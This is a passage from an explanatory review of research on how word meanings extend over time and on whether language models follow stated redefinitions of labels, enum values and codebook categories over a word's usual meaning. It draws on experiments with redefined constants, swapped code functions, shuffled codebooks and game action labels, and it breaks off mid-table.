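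The study also applied both kinds of training to existing language models and tested them on figurative language. The largest was LLaMA-7B, released in 2023. In one test, the model had to pick the right literal reading of figurative sentences, which came in pairs with opposite meanings. LLaMA-7B scored 89.1 percent without the training and 89.7 percent with analogical training. Training on plain chaining lowered its score to 83.4 percent, possibly because it pushed the vectors of related meanings too close together. LLaMA-7B is far weaker than the models of 2026, so its mistakes don't show what a current model would get wrong. But the gap between the two kinds of training suggests that plain similarity is too crude a rule for metaphors, even in a model that already handles most of them.

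### Which way metaphors run

The meta-sense study treated extension as equally possible in both directions, which Yu lists as a limitation. People easily extend "chicken" from the animal to its meat, but they don't extend "beef" from the meat to the animal. *Evolution of word meanings through metaphorical mapping* (Xu, Malt and Srinivasan, 2017) examined the direction of metaphors over 1,100 years of English.

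The study used a historical database in which lexicographers had recorded metaphors between areas of meaning such as textiles, plants, anger and pride. It kept 4,960 pairs of areas between which words had moved in only one direction. English speakers recruited online, 1,439 in total, rated 400 areas on one of six scales, such as how concrete the area is or how far it belongs to the external world rather than the mind. For each pair, a simple rule predicted that the more external area was the source of the metaphor and the less external one its target.

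This rule was right for 73.9 percent of the pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Concreteness did almost as well, at 73.5 percent, but the two ratings are so closely correlated that they largely measure the same thing. The other scales were much weaker, and the weakest, whether an area concerns living beings, was right for 52.6 percent. A statistical model that combined all six scales reached 77.1 percent on pairs it had not seen. The strongest sources included textiles, digestive organs and hardness, and the strongest targets included excitement, pride, anger and money. "Freezing" an account fits the pattern, since it applies a word from the physical world to money.

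About a quarter of the pairs still went against the rule. For example, "irritable" described a person's temper in 1662 but wasn't applied to skin until 1791. The study also assumed that a metaphor connected the two areas and predicted only its direction, so it can't predict which of the thousands of possible metaphors will occur. For labels, it suggests only that a word for something physical is more likely to be stretched to cover feelings and abstractions than the other way round.

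### The order in which senses appeared

Ramiro, Malt and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Algorithms in the Historical Emergence of Word Meanings*, tested chaining against the dates when senses entered English. They used the Historical Thesaurus of English, which records about 800,000 words and senses over more than 1,000 years, and selected 6,318 of the most frequent words. "Game", for instance, meant amusement in Old English and had come to mean a plot by 1250, a hunted animal by 1290 and its meat by 1848.

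Each model started with the oldest sense and had to predict the order of the others. In the exemplar model, the next sense was likely to be the one most similar, on average, to all the senses so far. The prototype model compared it with the most representative sense at that time, and nearest-neighbour chaining with whichever existing sense was closest. Two more models used only the oldest sense or only the latest one. The similarity between two senses came from their positions in the thesaurus, which arranges meanings in a tree:

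$$\text{sim}(a,b)=e^{-d(a,b)},\qquad d(a,b)=1-\frac{2p}{l_a+l_b}$$

Here $p$ is the number of tree levels that senses $a$ and $b$ share, and $l_a$ and $l_b$ are their depths. Two senses of "game", a festive social event and an ancient sporting contest, share two levels and lie at depths of five and six. Their distance is therefore 7/11, and their similarity is about 0.53.

Ramiro and colleagues scored each model by dividing the probability it gave to the true order of a word's senses by the probability of guessing that order at random. For a word with four senses, the probability of guessing correctly is one in six, because the oldest sense is given and the other three can come in six orders. All five models beat chance, and nearest-neighbour chaining beat the other four. This fits the idea that people extend a word by the shortest available step, even if the new sense is far from the original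 one.

At each step, though, the model chose only among senses that the word would later acquire. It did not predict whether "game" or some other word would get the new meaning, the choice that resembles picking an enum value.

### Words in competition

Habibi and colleagues studied a case in which words do compete, the choice of a classifier for a new noun in Chinese. Chinese speakers have to put a classifier between a number and the noun it counts, much as Japanese speakers use *hon* for long, thin objects. When the noun for "referendum" appeared around 2000, for example, speakers chose *cì*, which they already used with the nouns for employment, funding and speeches.

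The researchers compiled 8,371 pairings of classifiers and nouns, dated them from digitized books and had the models predict new pairings year by year from 1951 to 2003. They represented the nouns with vectors for their English translations, because vectors from modern Chinese text would have contained the pairings the models had to predict. A random choice among the 127 classifiers was right 1.6 percent of the time. The exemplar model did best, ahead of the prototype model and nearest-neighbour models with one to ten neighbours. Some of its errors were reasonable. For "merger", it predicted a classifier for events instead of the recorded one for business transactions.

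According to Yu and Xu's 2025 paper, Grewal and Xu (2020) also found that the exemplar model did best in their study of how English adjectives came to be used with new nouns. These results conflict with the thesaurus study, where nearest-neighbour chaining did best. Habibi and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suspect that how meaning is represented matters, since vectors learned from text may suit an exemplar model better than a tree built by lexicographers does. Their prototype was a plain average, which they warn is much simpler than the radial categories Lakoff described, so its weaker performance doesn't refute his theory.

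Yu and Xu's 2025 paper proposes a compromise in which a word has several averages, one for each cluster of similar uses. The model picks the clusters that minimize this sum:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{u\in C_k}\lVert u-\mu_k\rVert^2+\lambda K$$

$K$ is the number of clusters, $C_k$ is the set of uses in cluster $k$ and $\mu_k$ is their average. The first term measures how much detail the averages lose, and the second adds a penalty $\lambda$ for every cluster. If $\lambda$ is zero, each use gets its own cluster, which gives the exemplar model. If $\lambda$ is very large, there is only one cluster, which gives the prototype model. For the verb phrase "store in", the model found four clusters of nouns in the 1900s and seven in the 1980s, including a new one for information technology.

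On English verbs from 1850 to 2000, the exemplar model predicted new combinations less than one percentage point more accurately than the compromise did, and it stored more than 32 times as many items. A further test compared the models with people's judgments of how much 37 English words had changed in meaning since the nineteenth century. The exemplar model's correlation with these judgments was about zero (−0.01), against 0.25 for the prototype model and 0.27 for the compromise. With so few words and such weak correlations, the test can't show which model is closest to human thinking. But the result is a reason not to treat the exemplar formula as an established account of how people represent a word, let alone how language models do.

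### Frequent words attract new uses

In the classifier study, a rule that ignored meaning altogether was surprisingly successful. It gave every new noun the classifier that had gone with the largest number of different nouns so far, and it was right 29.6 percent of the time. Habibi and colleagues built this effect into their models by multiplying two quantities:

$$p(c\mid x)\propto f(x\mid c)\,p(c)$$

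The first, $f(x\mid c)$, measures how close the new noun $x$ is in meaning to the nouns that already go with classifier $c$. The second, $p(c)$, is the probability of the classifier before considering the noun, and it grows with the number of different nouns the classifier already goes with. Including $p(c)$ improved 12 of the 13 models tested. A word can therefore gain a new use because it is close in meaning, because it is widely used, or both.

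Counting the different nouns a word is used with predicted its extension to new ones better than counting its total occurrences. Habibi and colleagues connect this with research on grammar by the linguist Joan Bybee, who suggested that people may learn a very frequent combination as a fixed whole and not extend its parts to new cases. By this reasoning, "critical", which goes with illnesses, shortages, errors and much else, should take on new uses more easily than an equally common word that occurs in only a few set phrases.

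Frequency may also help explain the direction of metaphors. Xu and colleagues suggest that words for concrete things tend to be common, so they come to mind more readily when a speaker needs to express something new.

The effect can favour ordinary words over dramatic ones. The best model most reliably recovered *gè*, an extremely common classifier that fits almost anything. The nearest equivalent in the support desk's list is "normal", so if frequency affects a model's choice of values in the same way, it could make the model less likely to label a borderline ticket "critical", even though the word's meaning makes that label more likely.

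## Stated definitions against the usual meaning of a word

Chaining models predict which word people will extend when they have no agreed name for something. A language model on the support desk has more information, because its prompt defines "critical". Researchers have tested whether language models follow such definitions by giving familiar words and symbols new meanings. In 2023, models often ignored the new meaning, and larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. The best models of late 2026 almost always follow a short, explicit redefinition, but they still make many errors when the definition isn't in their input.

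### Redefined symbols and swapped functions

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest for tasks at which language models get worse as they grow. Xudong Shen's task, Redefine, was one of 11 winners among 99 entries. In one item, the model must give the first digit of π after the prompt redefines π as 462. It can answer 4, which follows the redefinition, or 3, which follows the usual value. The task has 1,244 such items, and people who checked a sample agreed with the intended answer every time.

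The contest's organisers scored each model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two answers. In every series of models, the smallest did better than guessing and the largest did worse than the smallest. In more than half of the series, the largest did no better than guessing. McKenzie and colleagues suggest a "strong prior" as the likely cause. A model can draw on its training text or on the prompt, and larger models seemed to rely more on the training text. Most of these models were trained only to predict text, but the decline also appeared in series trained further to follow instructions.

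Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, ran a similar test on computer code. In the programming language Python, *len* returns the length of something and *print* displays it, but a program may swap the two names:

```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

Once the first line has swapped `len` and `print`, the correct way to finish this function is `len(print(x))` instead of `print(len(x))`. The researchers took 1,000 functions from public code, put a similar swap in front of each, and compared the probabilities of the original ending and the corrected one. Every model gave the original ending a higher probability every time. In some families, including the early GPT-3 models, this preference grew stronger with model size.

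They also showed chat models both versions of a program and asked for the correct one. Two Claude models were right 10 to 18 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4 percent. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so the models were systematically choosing the usual version rather than confusing the two.

The original endings were real code from the internet, so the models may have seen some of them in training and preferred them partly for that reason. The test also covered only swaps of built-in functions. A swap is a demanding kind of redefinition because each name takes on the other's meaning. Researchers have swapped the definitions of category labels in the same way.

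### Redefined constants and units

Much larger models still had the problem. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 15 redefined constants, such as π and the speed of light, and on redefined units, such as a minute of 100 seconds. Some prompts gave a constant a new number, which for π was 4.5, 500 or −10. Others replaced one constant with another, such as π with Planck's constant. The questions ranged from the first digit of π to the surface area of the Earth.

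Stringli and colleagues called a response anchored if it would have been correct before the redefinition but was wrong after it. These are the results for three sizes of Meta's Llama model on the hardest questions, with constants replaced by very different ones:

| Model | Correct before redefinition | Anchored, open answer | Anchored, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 53% | 20% | 20% |
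| Llama 70B | 80% | 33% | 73% |
| Llama 405B | 73% | 53% | 93% |

The multiple-choice format made anchoring more common in the two larger models, probably because the usual answer was one of the options. An enum that includes "critical" likewise gives the model that option whether or not it fits.

The rise with size is less clear than it looks. Each percentage is based on about 15 questions, so 53 percent is eight answers. A model can also only anchor on an answer it has learned, and the smallest Llama had learned fewer. It also often refused to answer, which doesn't count as anchoring. On open questions without worked examples, refusals made up 56 percent of its completely wrong answers, compared with 1 percent for the largest model. Comparing the two larger models gives better evidence of a rise, because the 405B model had learned slightly fewer answers than the 70B one and still anchored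 more.

The results depended heavily on the difficulty of the question. When a constant had a new, unrealistic number and the question asked only for its first digit, neither the smallest nor the largest Llama ever anchored in its open answers. The question about the Earth's surface doesn't mention π, so the model has to connect the redefinition to a formula it needs. A careful person might also object that the Earth stays the same size whatever value someone assigns to π. Stringli and colleagues relied on the human agreement in the 2023 contest, where the questions were much easier, and did not test people on their own questions.

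Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. Worked examples with other redefinitions helped more, but for the average model the best and worst prompting methods differed by only 16 percentage points. Extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the study, reduced anchoring only slightly. Models anchored less on units than on constants.

### Current models and explicit redefinitions

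Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave the 1,244 items from the Redefine task to three recent models. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8 percent of them, and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0 percent. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinitions, both models gave the usual answer about 98 percent of the time, so their high scores came from the definitions and not from other hints in the questions.

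The third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was released in September 2026 and followed the stated meaning on only 63.0 percent of the items, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. Whether a model follows a stated definition therefore still depends heavily on the model. Wu and Xiao did not separate the effects of size and training, so their results don't explain why the OpenAI models do so well.

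These items are also easier than the support desk's tickets in two ways. First, each item states the redefinition explicitly and the question follows immediately, whereas the definition of "critical" is a short note among other declarations, and a long customer message may come after it. Second, 462 is so far from the usual value of π that the conflict is obvious. "Service down for all customers" only narrows the ordinary meaning of "critical", and a model can accept the definition and still overlook the narrowing.

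### When the definition is missing

Most of Wu and Xiao's study concerns readers who never see the definition. In one example, a distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. A separate clause requires the distributor to tell the manufacturer about anyone who uses the Trademarks without permission. Under the definition, this duty does not extend to a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. GPT-5.6-terra got this right when given both the clause and the definition, but wrong when given only the clause, which doesn't show that the contract's term is narrower than the ordinary word.

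Systems that search long documents and show a model only a few passages often leave out the definitions it needs. In Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, the selected passages included the relevant definition only 29 to 44 percent of the time. A model has the same problem when a tool's limits exist only in the code.

To find out which words cause the most trouble, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were common words with a new meaning, some were made-up words, and some were common words in their usual meaning. The models answered questions with four options about passages that used the terms but did not define them. These are the error rates on the questions that both models answered:

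| Kind of word | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, redefined | 156 | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 158 | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word, usual meaning | 142 | 14.8% | 4.2% |

GPT-6-astra was wrong almost three times as often about redefined common words as about invented ones, so unfamiliarity was not the main problem. A reader has to work out the meaning of an invented word from the passage, but can fall back on the usual meaning of a familiar word, which here is wrong. This suggests that a neutral name such as K7 could be safer than "critical" when a developer's definition may not reach the model.

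The three groups contain different terms and different questions, so comparing them is less controlled than replacing one label with another. Wu and Xiao also didn't check whether each wrong answer was the one the usual meaning implied. They write only that the pattern fits models falling back on a familiar interpretation.

### Stable errors and misleading confidence

Asking several times and taking the most common answer would remove many of these errors if they were random, but most remained when Wu and Xiao tried this with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model's first answer was wrong on 229 of 761 questions about the invented vocabularies. Wu and Xiao then collected ten more answers to each question, with some randomness in the choice of words. On 93 of the 229, all ten repeated the same wrong answer, and on 142 the majority was still wrong. Voting helped least with redefined common words, where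 65 percent of the errors remained, compared with 43 percent for words in their usual meaning.

On another 61 of the 229 questions (27 percent), all ten later answers were correct, so none matched the first. This rate is hard to explain. The first answer should have been the model's most probable choice, with a probability of at least one in four, and ten random draws would then all miss it less than 6 percent of the time. The first and later runs may have differed in some way other than randomness, so the exact share of stable errors is uncertain.

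A second model isn't an independent check. DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78 percent of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with the 29 percent expected if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap may come from hard or faulty questions.

Stated confidence was also a poor predictor of these errors. Wu and Xiao measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer came with lower stated confidence than a randomly chosen correct one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.62 over all the questions but only 0.46 on redefined common words. Disagreement among its ten answers did slightly better on those words, at 0.56. The model's confidence didn't drop on these errors because the word's usual meaning gave a sensible answer.

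Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that reports its own confidence, scored 0.64 on contract questions without a definition and 0.87 with one. The definition also changed which questions it got wrong. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), which tested nine models on labelling toxic text, reports that models can confidently follow a definition that doesn't match the task, so high confidence doesn't show that a definition is the right one.

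### What supplying the definition repairs

Giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the original definitions of the invented vocabularies raised its accuracy from 69.9 to 96.6 percent. The definitions corrected 209 answers and made 6 correct ones wrong. With a short explanation that another model had drafted from the source, accuracy was 94.9 percent.

Wu and Xiao also had the model write its own explanation of each term before answering, without seeing the source. This barely helped. It corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong, for an accuracy of 70.8 percent. Telling a model to think about what "critical" means before it sets a priority therefore can't replace giving it the definition, because the model can only supply the meaning it already associates with the word.

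Some questions shared words with the definitions, so the model could have matched words without understanding them. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions without this overlap. The definition still raised accuracy from 61.7 to 91.1 percent, while the model's own explanation lowered it to 54.4 percent.

Results on real contracts were less consistent. On 1,500 questions, definitions raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy only from 78.7 to 84.0 percent. They corrected 163 of the original 320 errors but made 83 correct answers wrong. On a separate set of 671 contract questions, which Wu and Xiao built differently, the original wording raised accuracy from 77.2 to 98.2 percent. So definitions in contracts can work nearly as well as those in the invented vocabularies, but not for every kind of question.

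The errors that remained in the larger set could have several causes. A definition may refer to another clause or to an exhibit that the reader doesn't have, or the model may have the definition and misapply it. A model sorted the 157 remaining errors by likely cause and attributed 53 to the usual meaning of the defined word and 39 to faulty questions, but Wu and Xiao don't treat this sorting as reliable.

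Faulty questions are a serious concern because models drafted most of the questions and answer keys. Two other models checked 20 questions from each source. Both supported the stored answer on 18 of the questions about invented vocabularies but on only 13 of those about contracts. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 questions, most of them chosen because the checking models had disagreed, and found that 14 were invalid or lacked enough support in the source. That sample can't show how common such faults are overall. Still, the results for invented vocabularies are more reliable than those for contracts, and some of the remaining contract "errors" may be correct answers.

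Wu and Xiao also tried to predict which questions a model would get wrong. Using the answer key, they ranked the questions by how little probability a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, put on the correct option. When they paired a question that DeepSeek V4 Flash got wrong with one it got right, the question it got wrong ranked higher about 85 percent of the time. The method worked just as well for words in their usual meaning, so it detects difficult questions in general rather than conflicts of meaning. It can help a developer choose test cases, but it can't catch errors in live use, where nobody has the answer key.

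The distance between the source's definition and the model's own explanation of the term would be a more direct predictor. Wu and Xiao turned both texts into vectors and compared this distance with the share of a term's questions that the definition repaired. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none, was 0.45 for the invented vocabularies, but only 0.18 for glossaries from Reddit communities and −0.09 for the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange. The weak correlations make sense if the result depends on the individual case, since specified and ordinary meanings that are far apart can still agree about a particular ticket, and nearly identical ones can disagree about it.

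### When later text weakens a definition

A definition can also lose its effect because of what comes after it. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told a model to interpret one word as another, added a single sentence, and then gave the model an unfinished sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". They recorded how probable each of the two words was as the next word. They combined 30 common words into 870 ordered pairs, counting "letter means mouse" and "mouse means letter" separately.

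The redefinition worked when nothing followed it. Under "letter means mouse", the average probability of the redefined word in sentences like the one about the cat rose from 0 to 59 percent, and that of the normal word fell from 18 to 2 percent. The added sentence then used one of the two words, either normally or in the other's place:

| Condition | Redefinition | Added sentence | Effect on the redefinition |
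|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | letter means mouse | The letter eats crumbs | Preserved |
| Contradicting | mouse means letter | The letter eats crumbs | Reversed |
| Competing | letter means mouse | The mouse eats crumbs | Reversed |
| Compatible | mouse means letter | The mouse eats crumbs | Weakened |

In the reinforcing condition, the sentence uses "letter" for an animal, as the redefinition requires, and the probabilities hardly change. In the contradicting condition, the redefinition makes "mouse" stand for something people post, but the same sentence uses "letter" for the animal. The probability of "mouse" falls sharply and that of "letter" rises, much as if the prompt had given the reverse instruction.

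In the competing condition, an ordinary sentence is enough to produce a reversal. The redefinition makes "letter" the word for the animal, but the sentence calls it a mouse, as people normally do, and the model goes back to "mouse". In the compatible condition, "mouse" is the redefined word, and the sentence uses it in its old sense. This shows that "mouse" still has its old meaning, but not what to call a letter. "Mouse" becomes less likely, without a matching rise for "letter".

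The same sentences had little effect without a redefinition, so the results depend on having both. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model treats a redefinition as evidence that later text can revise. But they acknowledge that the model may simply be repeating words it has just read. Repetition is consistent with both reversals, where the word that gains probability is the one in the added sentence. It doesn't explain the compatible condition, where the sentence contains "mouse" and "mouse" becomes less likely. But that result is the least reliable of the four, because when the researchers tried four other wordings of the instruction on 56 of the pairs, the weakening appeared clearly with only one of them.

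The study tested only Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024. The model had to produce the next word without reasoning first, and a current model might resolve the conflict differently. The 870 pairs reuse the same 30 words, and many mix parts of speech, such as "truth" and "run". The instruction also concerns how to interpret a word, while the test measures which word the model produces.

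An angry support desk customer who writes "this is critical" about a wrong invoice is using the word in its ordinary sense after the prompt has redefined it. This resembles the compatible condition, so the experiment suggests at most that the message weakens the definition. A developer can test for this by running the same complaint with and without the word "critical".

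## Permitted values, category labels and action labels

An enum makes a model pick one of several familiar words. Much of the evidence about this kind of choice comes from political science, where researchers use language models to sort news reports and party platforms into categories. Their codebooks list and define the permitted labels, so they work like enums with long descriptions. When a definition conflicts with its label, open models of up to 70 billion parameters rarely follow the definition.

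### When the name and the definition agree

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of one event, in which an Algerian activist announces a hunger strike against abuses by the security forces, stages the strike, or ends it after negotiations. Under the paper's codebook, the correct labels are THREATEN for the announcement, PROTEST for the strike and YIELD for its end. A model could label the strike correctly without applying the codebook, because people would call it a protest anyway. Only the other two reports test whether the model applied the codebook, so a model that doesn't apply the definitions will still score high on a test set with few such cases.

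Codebooks also define the same word differently. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) reports that one American project counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while an older coding scheme excludes them. A model that applies the same definition of protest under both will mislabel these rallies under one of them.

Wrong answers are hard to interpret too. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) points out that when a model and a human coder disagree, the model may have broken a clear rule, the codebook may be unclear, or the human may have made the mistake. It cites a codebook whose original coders reached 0.78 agreement after several rounds of training, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43.

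A more direct test is to change the names and keep the definitions. Tai and Li replace all the names with codes such as L001 and compare the results for each category $k$:

$$\Delta_k^{\text{name}}=F1_k^{\text{text}}-F1_k^{\text{anon}}$$

F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a model finds the cases that belong to a category and leaves out the ones that don't. A positive difference means the model did better with the ordinary name than with the code. The reason may be harmless, since a meaningful name is also easier than a number to match with its entry in a long codebook.

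In early tests of this kind, on open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, Halterman and Keith replaced label names with generic labels in one test and swapped names between definitions in another. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites these tests as evidence that such changes can substantially affect performance.

He and colleagues adapted both tests and found that four open models did poorly after a swap. They warn that the results don't isolate the effect of familiar meanings, because the original names remained in the instructions and some definitions. When they reversed the order of the codebook entries without changing any name or definition, 21.2 percent of the answers changed, so some of the change after a renaming may be ordinary instability.

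In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) swapped and altered label definitions across several datasets. Models often relied on their own understanding of a label rather than the definition provided, especially in general tasks. Explicit definitions helped more in specialised tasks.

### The reassignment audit

Mishra and colleagues set names and definitions against each other and recorded which one the answers matched. If a codebook has labels $\ell_1$ to $\ell_J$ with definitions $d_1$ to $d_J$, their audit builds a new codebook:

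$$\mathcal{D}_\pi=\{(\ell_{\pi(j)},d_j):j=1,\dots,J\},\qquad \pi(j)\neq j$$

Here $\pi$ is a shuffle that gives every definition the label of some other definition, so no label keeps its own.

Halterman and Keith reproduce a news report from a dataset on political violence in Pakistan. In the report, Shia schoolboys demonstrate for the release of a detained student and meet Rangers, a state security force, at a barricade, where scuffles and firing break out. In the original codebook, VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION covers crowds that gather over a political event and become violent. RIOT covers clashes between groups when neither is a state force, so the report belongs under VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION.

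Suppose the shuffle attaches the definition of a demonstration to ASSASSINATION and the definition of a riot to VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION. The audit would then classify the model's answer as follows:

| Answer | Classification |
|---|---|
| ASSASSINATION | Definition: the label now attached to the matching definition |
| VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION | Original: the label from before the shuffle |
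| RIOT, or any other permitted label | Other |
| Text that contains no permitted label | Invalid |

Mishra and colleagues ran ten shuffles on 1,000 documents from each of three collections. These are the average results for Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

| Documents | Labels | Definition | Original | Other | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | 8 | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
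| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Party platforms | 49 | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

Picking labels at random would match the supplied definition 12.5 percent of the time with 8 labels, 8.3 percent with 12 and 2 percent with 49. Mistral-7B did little better than chance on two collections and slightly worse than chance on the protest reports.

The definitions still made a difference in some cases. On the protest reports, Mistral-7B scored about the same with the correct definitions as with the names alone (F1 of 0.658 and 0.665), but on political violence the correct definitions raised its score from 0.449 to 0.548. After the shuffle, most of its answers on political violence matched neither the definition nor the original label, so the conflicting text evidently disrupted its labeling.

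The audit may exaggerate how strongly names affect a model. Mishra and colleagues changed only the label attached to each entry. In the version that Halterman and Keith reproduce, the definition of a demonstration begins "A violent political demonstration is characterized as". After the shuffle, the definition under ASSASSINATION would probably still contain the original name, so even a model that read the definition closely might return to that name. A careful person might also suspect a printing error in this entry.

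The test also differs from the support desk's problem, because the shuffle replaces a label's meaning instead of narrowing it. Mishra and colleagues note that their audit tests whether a model adopts a new pairing of labels and definitions, not new category boundaries. Its percentages therefore don't measure how often models stretch a label's meaning.

### Fine-tuning strengthens the old labels

Halterman and Keith report that fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, improved performance by up to 55 percent when they used human-coded examples. But a model can improve in this way by learning which label usually goes with which kind of text, without relying more on the definitions.

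Mishra and colleagues tested this by repeating the audit on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B before and after fine-tuning, using three collections for a total of six comparisons. In all six, fine-tuning improved performance under the normal codebook but also raised agreement with the original labels under the shuffled codebooks by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points.

Agreement with the supplied definitions changed little. It fell for both models on the protest reports and showed no reliable change in three other comparisons. It rose only for Llama on party platforms, by 2.0 points, while agreement with the original labels rose by 4.6 points in the same comparison.

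A likely reason is that the labels kept the same meaning throughout the training data, so a model could do well without consulting a definition. If the support desk trained a model on old tickets and later narrowed the definition of "critical", the model might keep using the word in its old sense.

### Labelled examples can outweigh definitions

Many developers put a few labelled examples in the prompt. Early studies of how models use these examples altered the labels. Min and colleagues (2022) assigned labels at random and found that this sometimes made little difference. Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels and found that models, particularly larger ones, could also learn a new mapping from the examples.

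Mishra and colleagues studied what happens when examples and definitions conflict. For each document, they retrieved the most similar human-labelled texts and put them in the prompt. They swapped the definitions of two labels, such as PROTEST and RALLY or ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM. In one condition, the examples kept their original labels and so contradicted the new definitions. In another, the researchers relabelled the examples to match. As a control, they kept the contradictory examples but replaced the familiar label names with neutral identifiers.

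The table gives the F1 scores, which count an answer as correct if it follows the swapped definitions:

| Documents | Model | Contradictory examples | Contradictory examples, neutral names | Matching examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest reports | Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.567 |
| Protest reports | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.279 | 0.454 | 0.597 |
| Political violence | Mistral-7B | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.739 |
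| Political violence | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.392 | 0.418 | 0.793 |
| Party platforms | Mistral-7B | 0.415 | 0.416 | 0.529 |
| Party platforms | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.433 | 0.538 | 0.563 |

On the protest reports, neutral names greatly improved the scores even though the examples still contradicted the definitions, so the familiar words "protest" and "rally" were a large part of the problem. On political violence, neutral names helped very little but relabelled examples helped a lot, so the examples were probably the main obstacle. The party platforms are a weaker test because the two swapped labels applied to only about 18 percent of the documents.

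Relabelled examples also worked when every definition received a different label. Mistral-7B's scores rose from 0.02 or 0.03 with contradictory examples to between 0.49 and 0.70 with matching ones. The model could have copied the labels of similar texts, so this doesn't show that the examples taught it to read the definitions. With the original labels, a simple vote among the retrieved examples, without a language model, achieved 74 to 93 percent of the improvement that the examples brought Mistral-7B on party platforms and political violence.

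Correct definitions can partly protect against misleading examples. When Mishra and colleagues swapped two labels in the examples alone, Llama-3.3-70B switched to the wrong one of the pair in 69 percent of the relevant protest reports. Adding the original codebook to the prompt lowered this to 20 percent. On political violence, it lowered the rate only from 89 to 79 percent.

If the support desk's prompt contains an old example that labels an angry customer's ticket "critical", the example could override the definition. The resulting error would look like stretching, but the model might only be copying the example.

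### Larger and newer models

Mishra and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the audit on other models, with one shuffle and 200 documents per collection. Llama-3.3-70B matched the supplied definitions in 24.5 percent of protest reports, 24.5 percent of reports on political violence and none of the party platforms. It matched the original labels in 57.0, 45.0 and 49.5 percent, respectively. The much smaller Llama-3-8B matched the original labels less often, in 45.5, 32.5 and 31.5 percent.

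This resembles the older finding that larger models return to a word's usual meaning more often. But the two Llama models come from different releases, and the larger one is also better at the original task, which alone would produce more original labels and fewer random errors.

No one appears to have published a reassignment audit of a frontier model. The nearest evidence is Wu and Xiao's test of explicit redefinitions, which the best model passed almost perfectly. A model that good would probably do far better than Mistral-7B on a shuffled codebook. But the audit is harder, because a model has to keep track of up to 49 misleading names while it reads a document. One recent model often failed even on the simple redefinitions. The size of the effect in current commercial models is unknown.

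### Action labels in games

Economic games are a cleaner way to study names because the payoffs fix what each action does. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Typically, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always scores more in a single round, but two cooperators do better than two defectors.

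"Cooperate" sounds like praise and "defect" like an accusation, and such wording affects people. *Human behaviour through a LENS*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment by Eriksson and colleagues on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can decline. Players declined low offers more often when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff", although the money at stake was the same.

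Experimenters therefore often give the actions neutral names when they test language models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models using pairs of letters such as J and F as the names. The program drew a pair at random for each trial and varied the order of the options. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, so models can differ greatly even when no action is named "cooperate". Affonso reports no matching trials with the usual names, so the study doesn't measure their effect.

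Choosing the letters at random matters because even letters can bias a model's choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a bias towards the letter A that persisted when A was no longer listed first. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) always used A for the cooperative action, so a bias towards A would look like cooperation. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) used colours and numbers as labels and reversed them in some trials, which can reveal such a bias.

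Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, compared named and neutral actions under identical payoffs. Four open models each played 50 rounds against a copy of themselves and answered with a single word. Two of the conditions differed only in the labels, which were Cooperate and Defect in one and Circle and Square in the other. These are the average rates at which the first player chose the cooperative action:

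| Model | Cooperate / Defect | Circle / Square |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 52% |
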